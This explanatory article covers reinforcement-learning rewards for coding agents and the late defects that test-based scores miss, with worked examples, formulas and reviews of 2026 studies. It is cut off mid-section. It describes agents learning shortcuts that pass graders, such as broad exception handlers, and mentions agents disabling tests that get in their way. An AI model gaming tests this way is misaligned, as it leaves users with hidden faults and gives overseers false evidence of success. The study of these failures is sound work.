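# End-of-task rewards for coding agents and the defects they cannot see

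## How is a coding agent graded during training?

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands, edits code and runs tests until it submits a finished change. AI developers train such agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score usually comes from automated tests that run once, when the agent submits its work. But some faults appear only after the software has been in use for weeks or months. Researchers have therefore begun to ask what a model learns from scores given before these faults appear, and what could supplement those scores.

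### One training step

Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) published a full account of the procedure in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*. They started with an open model with 72 billion parameters and 7,249 tasks from real Python projects. Each task has a repository (the project's code at some past date), an issue (a bug report or request from the project's users), and tests that the project's own fix is known to pass.

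Each training step starts by drawing tasks from the pool. The current model attempts each task ten times, always from the same starting code. The attempts differ because the model picks each word at random, weighted by probability, and a different early choice can lead to a different fix. Within an attempt, the model writes a command, reads the output, and repeats until it issues the command "submit". The tests then run on the resulting code. The attempt earns 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fails, minus a penalty if it took too many steps. The training procedure compares the ten scores, updates the model, and starts the next step with the updated version.

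An *episode* is one attempt at one training task, from the instruction to the submitted code. The *policy* is the model in training, viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action. The *end-of-episode reward* is the score the grader computes when the attempt ends. The *advantage* measures how much better an attempt scored than the other attempts at the same task, and it determines how strongly the update reinforces that attempt.

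The method works well at raising the score it uses. On SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of bug fixing in real projects, Golubev and colleagues' model solved 11% of tasks at first, 20% after preliminary training on its own successful attempts, and 39% after reinforcement learning. Companies now run the same loop at a much larger scale. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on two models of that name, describes training steps that each cover 1,568 tasks of several kinds, including coding, with 16 attempts per task, or about 25,000 attempts in all. A typical attempt is more than 100,000 tokens (word fragments) long. The reinforcement learning for the larger model cost $2.6 million.

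### The two sets of tests

The usual method for obtaining the tests comes from Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), who built *SWE-bench*, a benchmark of 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. They looked for pull requests (proposed changes to a project) that the maintainers had accepted, that resolved an issue, and that changed the project's test files. For each one, they restored the project to its state just before the change, added the new tests, and ran the tests once without the human fix and once with it.

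Tests that fail on the first run and pass on the second are *fail-to-pass* tests. They check whether the fix does what the issue asked for. Tests that pass on both runs are *pass-to-pass* tests, and they check that the fix has not broken something that used to work. The model gets the issue and the code but not the new tests. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. A solution counts only if it passes every test in both sets, a rule restated in *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026).

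That standard is strict but covers a narrow range of behaviour. In SWE-bench, the pass-to-pass tests come only from the test files that the original pull request edited. If a fix breaks a distant part of the project whose tests are in another file, the attempt still passes. Running the project's whole test suite would close this gap, but the suite would still cover only behaviour that somebody had thought to test. Neither set of tests checks how easily the next programmer can change the code, or how the program handles inputs that nobody had seen at the time.

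Developers know that tests are incomplete. Xiaomi acknowledges that tests "may overlook required behavior" and describes an audit of its training tasks. A coding agent attempts each task four times, and a second agent reads the attempts, works out what a correct solution requires, and flags any case where its verdict differs from that of the tests. Xiaomi also reruns the tests eight times to remove those with unstable results. But the audit compares the tests with the written description of the task, so it can easily miss a fault that the description gives no hint of.

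Test-based rewards are very common. In *Reward Engineering for Reinforcement Learning in Software Tasks*, Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 50 papers from 2018 to 2025. They distinguish rewards based on running the code, on resemblance to a reference answer, and on the output of a learned model or an external analyser. Of the eight systems they list for resolving issues in real repositories, seven use rewards from running the code, and the eighth, SWE-RL, scores how closely a change resembles the human one. Across software tasks, they conclude that outcome rewards that a tool can verify "remain the anchor". Their survey leaves out papers that use a standard reward without analysing it, so it probably understates how widespread the plain pass-or-fail score is.

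CodeRL, an early system in the survey, used a variation on that score: 1 for passing all tests, −0.3 for failing any, −0.6 for a crash and −1 for code that would not compile. Another option is to reward the share of tests passed. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) compares this with the all-or-nothing score and finds that the model learned faster early on but did not end up better overall. By the end, it did slightly better with one try per problem and worse with many. Partial credit changes how much the model learns from a failed attempt, but neither scheme penalizes a fault that none of the tests touch.

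### From scores to an update

A raw score of 1 means little without knowing how hard the task was. The now common way to allow for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each attempt with the others at the same task:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

Here r_i is the reward of attempt i, A_i is its advantage, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the rewards in its group. Suppose four out of ten attempts pass. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, so each passing attempt has an advantage of 0.6 / 0.49, or about 1.22, and each failing one has −0.4 / 0.49, or about −0.82.

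The update then changes the model's parameters to increase a sum over all the tokens the model wrote in all attempts. Each token's term in the sum is the advantage times the logarithm of that token's probability. A positive advantage makes the tokens of an attempt more likely in similar situations, and a negative one makes them less likely. Practical versions also limit how much a single step can change the model. As Golubev and colleagues describe it, every token of an attempt receives the same advantage, so if the attempt passes, a careless line of code gets the same reinforcement as the line that fixed the bug.

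Some developers, including Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) in *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL*, subtract the mean but leave out the division. The two versions compare as follows for a group of ten.

| Attempts that pass | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure | Pass, without division | Failure, without division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | +3.00 | −0.33 | +0.90 | −0.10 |
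| 4 of 10 | +1.22 | −0.82 | +0.60 | −0.40 |
| 9 of 10 | +0.33 | −3.00 | +0.10 | −0.90 |

Under either version, a passing attempt therefore gets a large advantage when few others in its group pass, and a small one when most do. If all ten attempts pass, or all ten fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Golubev and colleagues drop such attempts, and so does Xiaomi. Dong and colleagues point out that with pass-or-fail rewards, all passing attempts in a group get the same advantage, however much they differ in quality. To address this, they have a second model read the passing solutions and rank them.

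### One bug, two fixes

A small invented example shows what that equality can hide. A shop runs a program that imports a file of payments from its bank every night and enters them in a ledger. One night the import crashes. The bank has begun to include card checks, in which no money moves, and it leaves the amount field empty for them. The issue asks for such rows to count as zero. Here are two fixes in Python, where `text` holds the contents of the amount field:

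```python
# Clean fix
if text == "":
    amount = Decimal("0")
else:
    amount = Decimal(text)

# Shortcut
try:
    amount = Decimal(text)
except Exception:
    amount = Decimal("0")
```

When a Python operation fails, it raises an exception, which stops the program unless the surrounding code catches it. The clean fix deals with only the case the issue describes. The second fix uses a broad exception handler that sets the amount to zero if the conversion to a number fails for any reason.

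The fail-to-pass test imports a file with an empty amount and checks that the row counts as zero. The pass-to-pass tests import ordinary files and check the totals. Both fixes pass every test. They behave identically on every file the bank has sent so far and would differ only on an amount that the program cannot read. Both earn a reward of 1, and if they belong to the group of ten with four passes, both get an advantage of 1.22.

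Three weeks later the bank starts writing large amounts with a comma, as in "1,250.00", which the conversion cannot handle. With the clean fix, the import stops at the first such row with an error message, and somebody repairs it that morning. With the broad handler, the import runs to the end and records every large payment as zero. This happens every night until a customer who has paid complains about a reminder. By then the ledger has to be corrected as well as the program.

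The clean fix does not handle the comma either, but it is better because it fails visibly. The second fix is a *shortcut*, meaning that it passes the grader while skipping work the task's purpose required. Here, that work is determining which failures are harmless. Experienced reviewers know this pattern, and the review criteria in *OmniCode* (2026), a benchmark for software agents, include a warning against "swallowing unexpected exceptions". A test-based reward has no such criterion, so whether training moves the agent toward the shortcut depends on how often each kind of fix passes.

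### Three kinds of late cost

The wrong ledger is an example of *delayed harm*, meaning damage or extra work that a change causes after its episode is scored. Delayed harm arises in at least three ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Sometimes a change immediately breaks behaviour that no test covers. A contributor to pytest, a widely used Python testing tool, changed how it recognises virtual environments, the separate folders where programmers install a project's packages. The new code, which looked for a standard marker file, passed its tests and a human review. But conda, a popular package manager, does not create that file, so for conda users pytest began to collect test files from installed packages. The problem surfaced 23 days later.

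The pytest case comes from *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026). The paper collects 212 accepted changes from 35 projects, each with a later change that repaired a defect in the first. The median gap between the two was 88 days. In 129 of the 212 cases, the test for the defect failed because of a wrong result, with no crash to draw attention to it. Patel and colleagues then gave the original tasks to agents built on eleven models and ran both the original tests and the tests from the later repair. On average, the agents passed the original tests in 60.7% of cases, but they passed those tests and also avoided the later defect in only 14.8%. So about three quarters of the solutions that an ordinary grader would have scored as perfect had a *latent defect*, a fault that is present when the task ends but that no check run at that time reveals. The study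 included only tasks on which a human had already introduced a defect, so it doesn't estimate how common latent defects are in general. It does show that passing the original tests is weak evidence that a fix has no latent defects.

In other cases the code does everything it should but is harder to change or extend than it needs to be. This is called *code debt*. Suppose the shop has four import programs for four banks, and an agent pastes the same correct fix into each one instead of writing a shared function. Customers won't notice, but the next change to the rule has to be made in four places, and sooner or later somebody will miss one. Tests of present behaviour cannot detect code debt, however many there are, because the present behaviour is right.

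Later work can go badly because of code debt or because of undetected mistakes, and the two are easy to confuse. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) separated them by giving agents the same kind of follow-up request on three foundations: human code, agent code that had passed hidden tests, and agent code that had failed them without the agent knowing. For every model, the success rate on agent code that had passed was within four percentage points of the rate on human code. Requests failed about twice as often on a broken foundation as on a clean one, so in that setting mistakes did much more damage than awkward code. The comparison does not carry over directly to training, because a grader with the same hidden tests would have given the failed work a zero, and the defects that matter for an end-of-episode reward are the ones its tests miss.

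The third kind of problem appears only when conditions change. The shortcut in the payments program is an example. On the day of the change, no file contained a comma and every total was correct. The fault showed up only when the bank changed its format; in other programs the trigger might be a new version of a library or ten times as many users. A test written on the first day could have caught it, but only if somebody had thought to try an amount with a comma, which no bank had yet sent. This kind is not always easy to distinguish from the first. For each of their 212 pairs, Patel and colleagues confirmed that the later test already fails on the original change, which proves that the fault was in the code from the start. A test with a comma in it would also have failed on the shortcut from the start, three weeks before any payment went wrong.

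## Why does a defect found weeks later not change what the agent learns?

The agent received a reward of 1 for the broad exception handler in the payments program on the day it submitted the fix, three weeks before the ledger went wrong. An update that uses this reward immediately makes such handlers more likely, and nobody corrects the update later. During training, the ledger never even goes wrong, because no shop uses the submitted fix. For a training attempt, the later harm is the harm the change would cause if somebody used it.

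### The missing term

As before, r_i is the end-of-episode reward of attempt i. Let c_i be its *late cost*, the delayed harm from the change, measured on the same scale as the reward. The true value of the attempt is then:

v_i = r_i − c_i

A late cost of 0.5 means later problems cancel half the value of passing. For a failed attempt, c_i is zero, assuming nobody would adopt the change.

The late cost depends on the future as well as on the code. If the bank never changes its file format, the broad handler does no harm. *Can software factories actually work?*, an article from the product analytics company PostHog, quotes a research paper: "Every design decision in software engineering is a compromise with unknown future requirements." So c_i is an average over the things that might happen next, and nobody knows it exactly on the day of the change. The argument holds as long as this average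 is higher for some kinds of code than for others.

The policy update, in the version without division by the standard deviation, is:

update = average over all attempts of A_i × ∇ log P_i, where A_i = r_i − mean reward

P_i is the probability the model gave to everything it wrote in attempt i, and ∇ log P_i is the change in the model's parameters that raises this probability fastest. The formula does not include the late cost c_i.

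Over many attempts, this update moves the policy in the direction that raises its expected reward, E[r]. A developer who cares about true value would want to raise E[r] − E[c] instead. Leaving out E[c] biases the update, and more attempts don't correct that bias. Ten times as many attempts would reduce the noise from luck in individual attempts and give a more precise estimate of how to raise the reward, but the gap between reward and true value would stay the same.

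Test-based training can still indirectly reduce defects found weeks later. If careless attempts fail the tests more often than careful ones, training makes carelessness rarer, and the later defects it causes become rarer too. Training affects these defects only to the extent that they correlate with something the grader measures.

### Discounting and sparse rewards

Reinforcement learning has a standard way of handling time, and it is natural to suspect it here. A *discount factor*, written γ and set between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later. If x_t is the reward at step t and the episode has T steps, the total that training tries to raise is:

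x_1 + γ x_2 + γ² x_3 + … + γ^(T−1) x_T

The sum of rewards stops at step T, when the tests run. The comma in the bank's file arrives after that, so the sum includes no reward for it. Raising γ doesn't change this, because γ only sets the weight of rewards already in the sum. With γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.00004 of its face value, which would make an agent short-sighted. Raising γ to 1 corrects that by giving every reward full weight. Training for coding agents often works this way already. When every token of an attempt gets the same advantage, as in Golubev and colleagues' procedure, early actions get as much credit as late ones.

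Sparse rewards are another difficulty. An attempt may involve hundreds of commands but receive a single score at the end, so it is unclear which commands contributed to it. Researchers call this the *credit assignment* problem, and it gets easier with more data. Suppose half of all attempts leave behind a debugging message that has no effect on the tests. The message turns up at the same rate in passing and failing attempts, so its positive and negative advantages cancel out on average. The line that fixes the bug turns up mostly in passing attempts, so its reinforcement accumulates. More data doesn't help in the same way with the harm from a defect found weeks later, because none of the scores reflects that harm. Learning from it requires information from outside the episode, or at least a prediction of it, rather than a better way to divide a known score among the steps.

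### Indifference and selection

Training does not discourage shortcuts because the reward has no term for defects found later. Whether training encourages shortcuts is a separate question, though public discussion often confuses the two.

Suppose that broad handlers and clean fixes pass equally often and take equally long. Their average advantages are then the same, so training does not systematically favor either. If the model wrote broad handlers in a fifth of its attempts before training, it will write them in roughly a fifth afterwards. The resulting code may be poor, but the reward did not make it worse. The share may drift by chance, because each update relies on a limited number of attempts, and the reward does not correct this drift.

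For training to *select* shortcuts, they have to score higher on average than clean fixes. They may do so partly because a shortcut often works even when the agent has misunderstood the problem, whereas a clean fix then fails. In a variant of the payments example, the amount field for a card check holds a single space. An agent that writes `if text == ""` without opening a sample file will fail the test, because a space is not an empty string. An agent that writes the broad handler will pass, because the handler catches the failed conversion whatever caused it.

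Training may also favor shortcuts because they take fewer steps. Golubev and colleagues subtract a penalty from attempts that take too many steps, and any training system has to cut off attempts that run on indefinitely. If a clean fix requires reading three more files, some attempts at it will run out of steps and score badly even though the approach was right. The shortcut then earns a higher average reward, although the tests would accept both finished versions.

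The broad handler can also pass less often than the careful fix. For example, a pass-to-pass test might check that the import stops with an error when a file is corrupt, and the broad handler would fail it. Some good habits, such as reproducing a bug before fixing it, probably raise the pass rate, and if they do, training strengthens them. How often each kind of fix passes will vary with the task and the shortcut, and the only way to find out is to measure it on real agents.

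### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how far selection can go. On a certain class of tasks, a model takes a shortcut in 20% of its attempts and tries a clean fix in the other 80%. Shortcuts pass 90% of the time and clean fixes 60%. Of the shortcuts that pass, 80% later cause harm, scored at 0.5 each, while clean fixes cause none. The average later harm per shortcut attempt is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36.

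| Average per attempt | Shortcut | Clean fix | Shortcut minus clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-of-episode reward | 0.90 | 0.60 | +0.30 |
| Late cost | 0.36 | 0 | +0.36 |
| True value | 0.54 | 0.60 | −0.06 |

The mean reward over all attempts is 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.66, so the average advantage is +0.24 for a shortcut and −0.06 for a clean fix. If the scores also counted defects found later, the mean would be 0.588, and the average advantages would be about −0.05 for a shortcut and +0.01 for a clean fix. Training would then push the model toward clean fixes instead of shortcuts.

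How much the mix changes depends on how strongly training favours the higher-scoring approach. The change is easiest to calculate in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the shortcut share and the clean share. At a 20% shortcut share, the ratio is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 and the log-odds are −1.39. Suppose that training as a whole adds ten times the difference in average score to the log-odds. This rule follows from a common training objective, in which the model maximises its average score minus a penalty for moving away from its original probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With a penalty weight of 0.1, and with the two approaches treated as the only options, the best policy under that objective is exactly the one the rule gives.

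With the end-of-episode reward, the difference is 0.30, so the log-odds rise by 3, to 1.61, and the shortcut share rises to 83%. With the true value, the difference is −0.06, so the log-odds fall by 0.6, to −1.99, and the share drops to 12%.

In the first case, the developer would see a success because the overall pass rate rises from 66% to 85%, even though the average true value falls from 0.59 to 0.55. In the second case, the true value rises slightly to 0.593, but the pass rate drops to about 64%. A developer who compared the two models by pass rate would choose the one with the lower true value.

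The result depends on how large the loss from later repairs is. In this example, the average loss for a shortcut that passes is k = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Let p_s and p_c be the pass rates for shortcuts and clean fixes. Training moves the model the wrong way when p_s is greater than p_c but p_s × (1 − k) is less than p_c. The second condition requires k to exceed 1 − p_c / p_s, which is one third here, so 0.4 is only just enough. If the loss from a troublesome shortcut were 0.3 instead of 0.5, k would be 0.24, and the shortcut would be the better choice even after counting the later repairs. Programmers sometimes make this choice deliberately, shipping a quick fix and tidying up afterwards.

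When the two pass rates are close, even slight harm from late defects makes the shortcut the worse choice, but training also favors the shortcut only weakly. If shortcuts passed 62% of the time and clean fixes 60%, any k above about 0.03 would make shortcuts worse on true value, yet training by the same rule would raise their share only from 20% to 23%. The large shifts occur when shortcuts pass much more often, and they do damage only when the harm from late defects is also large.

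### The case against software factories

The fullest public statement of the argument is *Why Software Factories Fail*, a talk by Dex Horthy (2026), founder and chief executive of HumanLayer, which sells tools for coding with agents under human guidance. Horthy criticizes the "software factory", in which agents write, test and release code with little human involvement. StrongDM, a software company, runs an extreme version whose rules forbid people to write or review code (McCarthy, 2026, *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*). Horthy contends that such factories fail because of how developers train the models, a problem that better prompts and more review bots cannot fix.

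Horthy illustrates this with a benchmark task from fastlane, a Ruby project that crashed because its code did not check for a missing value. The grading works as in SWE-bench. Before the hidden tests run, the grader also undoes any changes the agent made to the test files, since agents sometimes disable tests that get in their way. Horthy grants that benchmarks and training tasks must be separate sets but argues that they have the same form. The training procedure that Golubev and colleagues published supports this. PostHog quotes the essay's conclusion that "there is no penalty for eroding codebase maintainability".

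That conclusion is correct for a reward based only on tests. Horthy also uses the missing penalty to explain why agents write needless exception handlers and type casts (instructions to treat a value as a different type, which can silence an error without removing its cause). The missing penalty alone would neither encourage nor discourage such code. Training makes it more common only if it also passes more often or takes less effort. This is plausible for exception handlers, for the reason given above, but Horthy gives no pass rates for either kind of code.

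The ordinary training loop produces no reward signal from later defects, because nobody uses the code or records what would have happened. The talk also says that when a team discovers a bad decision months later, it is hard to carry the reward signal back to that decision. This sounds like credit assignment over a very long episode, but a developer would first have to measure the later harm before working out which earlier decision to blame.

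Horthy's evidence that agents degrade a codebase is mostly experience, and Horthy acknowledges that no good benchmark existed to prove the claim. In July 2025 HumanLayer stopped reading the code its agents wrote. It eventually hit a fault the agents could not repair. While the site was down, its engineers had to dig through code they had not looked at for three months. Agentic AI Foundation's *Dex Horthy*, an interview from September 2026, describes a lightly supervised software factory that HumanLayer ran for three or four months. The team left questionable code in place to see whether the agents would recover. The agents did not, and the company shelved a codebase of 30,000 to 40,000 lines.

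These accounts support the claim that unsupervised agents can ruin a codebase, but they provide little evidence about the cause. In the same interview, Horthy suggests a cause other than the reward: agents imitate the code around them, so one bad pattern leads to more. A model that does this would spread bad patterns even if its training reward had accounted for every later problem, unless that training had also taught it not to copy them. To tell the two explanations apart, somebody would have to train models with different rewards and run them on the same long project. Horthy also cites a Faros AI report on 22,000 developers, in which heavy AI use was associated with 242.7% more incidents per pull request. But teams that adopt AI heavily may differ in other ways, and they also ship more code with less review, so this figure does not isolate the effect of the reward either.

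Horthy has a stake in the matter through HumanLayer, whose product is a workspace where people plan and review what agents do. At the time of the talk, the company was about to offer tools for checking software quality. Horthy recommends that people go back to reading the code and agree on its design before the agent starts. Horthy also doubts that judge models can supply the missing penalty and, according to PostHog, would prefer to grade agents on a specification revealed piece by piece. Horthy's stake does not affect the formal argument, but it is a reason for caution about Horthy's account of the problem's size.

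### Would better tests be enough?

In *Hunting Zombies*, Bau (2026) argues that testing a codebase of a million lines is harder than it seems. Bau therefore considers it a vast oversimplification to say that unread code poses little risk to a project with good enough tests, which Bau describes as the standard view among programmers. Bau was responding to a dispute between Andrew Kelley, the creator of the Zig programming language, and Jarred Sumner, the creator of the JavaScript runtime Bun, over whether tests can catch the bugs in a million lines of unreviewed code.

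For training, the tests need to catch fewer defects than that dispute suggests. They only have to catch enough that shortcuts no longer pass more often than clean fixes. In the worked example, 72% of shortcut attempts pass and later cause trouble. Suppose that additional tests catch a random half of these. The pass rate of shortcuts then drops from 90% to 54%, below the 60% of clean fixes. By the same rule as before, training now reduces the shortcut share to 12%, the same share as if the reward had accounted for the later trouble. Catching even 42% of the troublesome shortcuts would stop the shortcut share from increasing.

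Real tests tend to catch certain kinds of fault every time and miss other kinds every time, rather than catching a random half. Suppose the shortcuts come in two kinds, handlers that hide a malformed amount and handlers that hide a lost connection, each making up 10% of attempts at the start. The additional tests catch every troublesome case of the first kind and none of the second. They still catch half of all troublesome shortcuts, and the average pass rate of shortcuts is still 54%. But the malformed-amount handlers now pass only 18% of the time, while the lost-connection handlers pass 90% of the time. Under the same rule, the malformed-amount handlers nearly disappear, and the lost-connection handlers grow from 10% to 71% of all attempts.

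Better tests help a good deal if they cover many kinds of fault, but training will then shift the model toward the faults they still miss. Those may be numerous, judging by the latent defects that Patel and colleagues found in solutions that had passed the original tests, and they always include code debt. If copying a function into four places passes more often than restructuring the program around a shared one, more tests of the same sort will not change that. They may even widen the difference in pass rates, because restructuring changes more of the program and gives the agent more chances to break something.

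### Do good habits from pretraining survive?

Before reinforcement learning, a model goes through *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict very large amounts of text, including code that people wrote. Some of that code has survived review and years of maintenance. The people who wrote it had to deal with the consequences of their decisions, so the habits the model learns from it may already reflect problems that appear later and that the training reward leaves out. On this view, reinforcement learning teaches the agent to find and fix bugs, and the agent's coding style comes from people who had learned not to swallow exceptions.

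This is a good reply when shortcuts and clean fixes score equally, because training then has no systematic effect on the choice and the old habits mostly remain. Those habits also offer some protection when a shortcut is rare enough, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model tries. If the model takes a certain shortcut once in 1,000 attempts, only about 1% of groups of ten will contain it.

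If shortcuts score higher, good habits only slow the model's shift toward them. In the worked example, training added 3 to the log-odds. This table shows the effect of adding 3 for models with different starting habits, and then of adding 3 again, as a second round of training on the updated model would.

| Shortcut share at the start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83% | 99% |
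| 1% | 17% | 80% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 29% |

A developer can limit the change by penalising any departure from the pretrained model. But the penalty applies to useful new behaviour as well as to shortcuts, so it also limits the improvements that training is meant to produce.

Pretraining also teaches bad habits, because public code contains plenty of broad exception handlers and pasted functions. The code a model is working on partly determines whether it follows the good habits or the bad ones. If Horthy is right that agents copy the patterns they find, good habits from pretraining will be least reliable in codebases that are already in bad shape, where another shortcut is likely to do the most damage.

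### Does the market correct the reward?

Developers can abandon a model that leaves them with messy code. In *Slop Is Not Necessarily The Future*, Choi (2026) argues that this pressure will force AI companies to make their models write good code, which Choi defines as simple and easy to modify. An agent changing such code reads less of it and writes fewer new lines, so it uses fewer tokens and costs less to run. Complicated code gets more expensive as the project grows. Choi therefore expects the models that help teams ship reliable features fastest to take customers from the others. Choi works for Greptile, which sells AI code review.

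Two feedback loops shape coding models. The inner loop updates the model according to test results. In the outer loop, customers use the code for months, some switch to another model, and the company that lost them changes how it trains its next one. Problems that appear late affect the outer loop because customers have to deal with them. Much software work also involves changing existing code. At PostHog, 63% of changed lines are in existing files, and fixes are the largest category of changes, at 40%. A model that writes code that is easy to modify would save such a company a significant amount of money.

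But the outer loop provides very little information. Each training step in Xiaomi's procedure compares about 25,000 attempts and adjusts the model toward those that did better. In the market, customers compare a few models over months. A company that loses customers knows something is wrong, but not which of the model's habits caused it, and the real reason may have been price or speed. A customer who finds a corrupted ledger may not know which model wrote the faulty import, especially if the team has used several. Even if the company identifies the cause, it has to find a way to reward better code. Until it does, the inner loop keeps rewarding whatever passes the tests.

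The outer loop works faster when people still read the code. A reviewer can spot a swallowed exception and complain about it the day the agent writes it. PostHog's agents write about 70% of its pull requests, and its people at least skim 80% or more of those. In a factory like StrongDM's, nobody reads the code, so the same shortcut would go unnoticed until something failed or a later change proved difficult. So the teams that rely most on agents have the fewest chances to notice a bad habit early.

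Choi concedes that the incentives do not yet work this way, because most users get what they asked for and AI companies earn money for every token. Earning money per token can even work against the prediction, since code that takes more tokens to maintain brings in more revenue for the company whose model maintains it, at least until the customer finds something cheaper. A commenter called beloch raised another objection in dakshgupta's Hacker News thread *Slop is not necessarily the future*, arguing that economic pressure may lead companies to try to produce good code, but they can still fail.

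Choi argues that AI companies have a motive to reduce the costs of defects found late, and this may prove right in the long run. But the motive doesn't affect the agent's policy until a company changes something in training, such as the reward, tasks or data.

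## Do agents' changes make later work harder, and is the reward to blame?

The worked example about shortcuts used invented numbers. Applying its argument to real agents requires evidence that code which passes its tests still makes later work harder, and that reinforcement learning taught the agents to write such code. Two controlled studies from 2026 measure the effect on later work. In each, an agent attempts the same *follow-on task* (a change that builds on code from an earlier task) on two versions of a project, one written by people and one written partly by an agent.

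### The same issue on human code and agent code

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeThread, a method that builds this comparison from existing benchmarks. CodeThread takes a task from SWE-bench or a similar benchmark and empties some of the project's functions, leaving only their names and parameters. A language model describes what the functions did, and an agent writes them again from the description. The same model tries to resolve the benchmark's issue twice, once on the original project and once on the version with the agent's functions, and the benchmark's tests grade both results.

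The agent's functions have to pass all the existing tests, so an ordinary grader would have given them full marks. They also have to leave the issue unresolved, because otherwise there is no follow-on task. On SWE-bench Verified, 186 to 233 of 441 tasks met both conditions, depending on the model.

The study used 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks, covering 78 projects and ten programming languages. The main comparison uses the 406 tasks that met the conditions for all four models. The table shows the success rate on agent code minus the rate on human code, in percentage points.

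| Benchmark (shared tasks) | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (99) | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (32) | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro (259) | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench (16) | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

Models did worse on agent code than on human code in 12 of the 16 comparisons. The FeatBench row is weak evidence, because one task there is worth 6.2 points. GPT-5 is a more serious exception. It showed no overall loss on the three SWE-bench sets, solving 178 tasks on human code and 180 on agent code.

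In the models' combined full results, about 2,560 pairs of runs, the success rate was 53% on human code and 48% on agent code. In 454 pairs only one of the two runs succeeded, and in 64% of those it was the run on human code. If the two kinds of code were equally easy to build on, the split would be close to even. The average loss on agent code was largest for refactoring tasks, at 8.2 points, and smallest for bug fixes, at 4.1.

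The usual measures of maintainability did not explain the loss. Patel, Hou and colleagues fitted a regression to 405 of the pairs in which only one version succeeded, to predict which one it was. Two measures of complexity, which count the paths through a function or penalise nesting, and two measures of length did not improve the prediction when taken on the agent's first change. But when the agent's functions checked their inputs or handled errors differently from the human ones, the odds that the human version had succeeded were 1.83 times as high (95% interval 1.15 to 2.92). A judge model (a language model that grades code by reading it) identified these differences, and a human check confirmed 48 of 50 labels.

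In some cases the agent had added an error-raising check that the human function lacked. In other cases, the agent's function treated a missing attribute as an empty value, while the human function would have stopped with an error. This is similar to the broad exception handler in the payments program, and every existing test still passed.

However, the judge model traced the later failure to such a difference in only 54 of 262 cases, or about a fifth, and a difference is not always a fault. Developers wrote the benchmark's tests for a project that contained the human functions, so a test may require the exact error that the human function raises. The agent's version may then be a reasonable alternative that is incompatible with the later work.

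### Three tasks in a row

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, tested agents on longer sequences of work. Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 sequences of three tasks from the histories of 50 Python projects. An agent does each second and third task twice, once starting from the developers' code for the earlier tasks and once from its own earlier changes, whether or not they worked. The instruction, model and hidden tests stay the same. Pan and colleagues checked that the developers' changes, applied in order, keep the tests of earlier tasks passing, apart from a few that a later change deliberately made obsolete. If any other earlier test fails, the agent's code is responsible.

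Five agent systems, each tested with two models, produced 1,996 pairs of runs. Agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own code than in the paired runs (95% interval 4.1 to 7.2). On the first task, where both runs start from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the opposite direction, so chance variation between runs does not explain the loss. The loss grew from 4.0 points on second tasks to 7.2 on third tasks.

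A maintainer also wants earlier features to keep working. If success requires passing the tests of all earlier tasks too, the gap widens to 14.0 points. Most of it comes from *inherited test failures*, which are tests of earlier behaviour that already fail in the code a later task starts from. Two thirds of the agents' starting points had them.

| Later tasks | Pairs | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's own code | Difference (95% interval) |
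|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 (−16.1 to −11.9) |
| Agent's code fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 (−24.5 to −19.3) |
| Agent's code passes earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 (−0.9 to +5.5) |
| Passes, and next task not already done | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 (−0.5 to +6.1) |

The result in the second row is partly true by definition, since an agent that inherits a failing test and doesn't fix it cannot succeed. But the agents also solved the new task itself 7.6 points less often when they started from such code. In one project, an agent had to add a function that reads a file comparison from text. It split the text in a way that dropped the line endings, and the hidden tests failed. In the next task it reused its own faulty logic and failed again, although it solved the same task when it started from the developers' code.

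When the inherited code passed all earlier tests, the disadvantage disappeared. The last row leaves out 10 tasks that the agent's earlier changes had already completed and 18 that the researchers could not check. The interval in that row excludes a loss of more than half a point. Pan and colleagues also tested six properties of the agents' earlier changes, including size, complexity and how many other parts of the program they affected, but none predicted when a passing change would hinder the next task. The researchers conclude that agents leave behind failing tests rather than code that is harder to maintain.

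### Failures the reward would have caught

Inherited test failures support the argument about end-of-episode rewards only if the change that caused them had earned a good score. In SWE-Maintain, most of the changes that caused such failures had not, which can be worked out from the published results.

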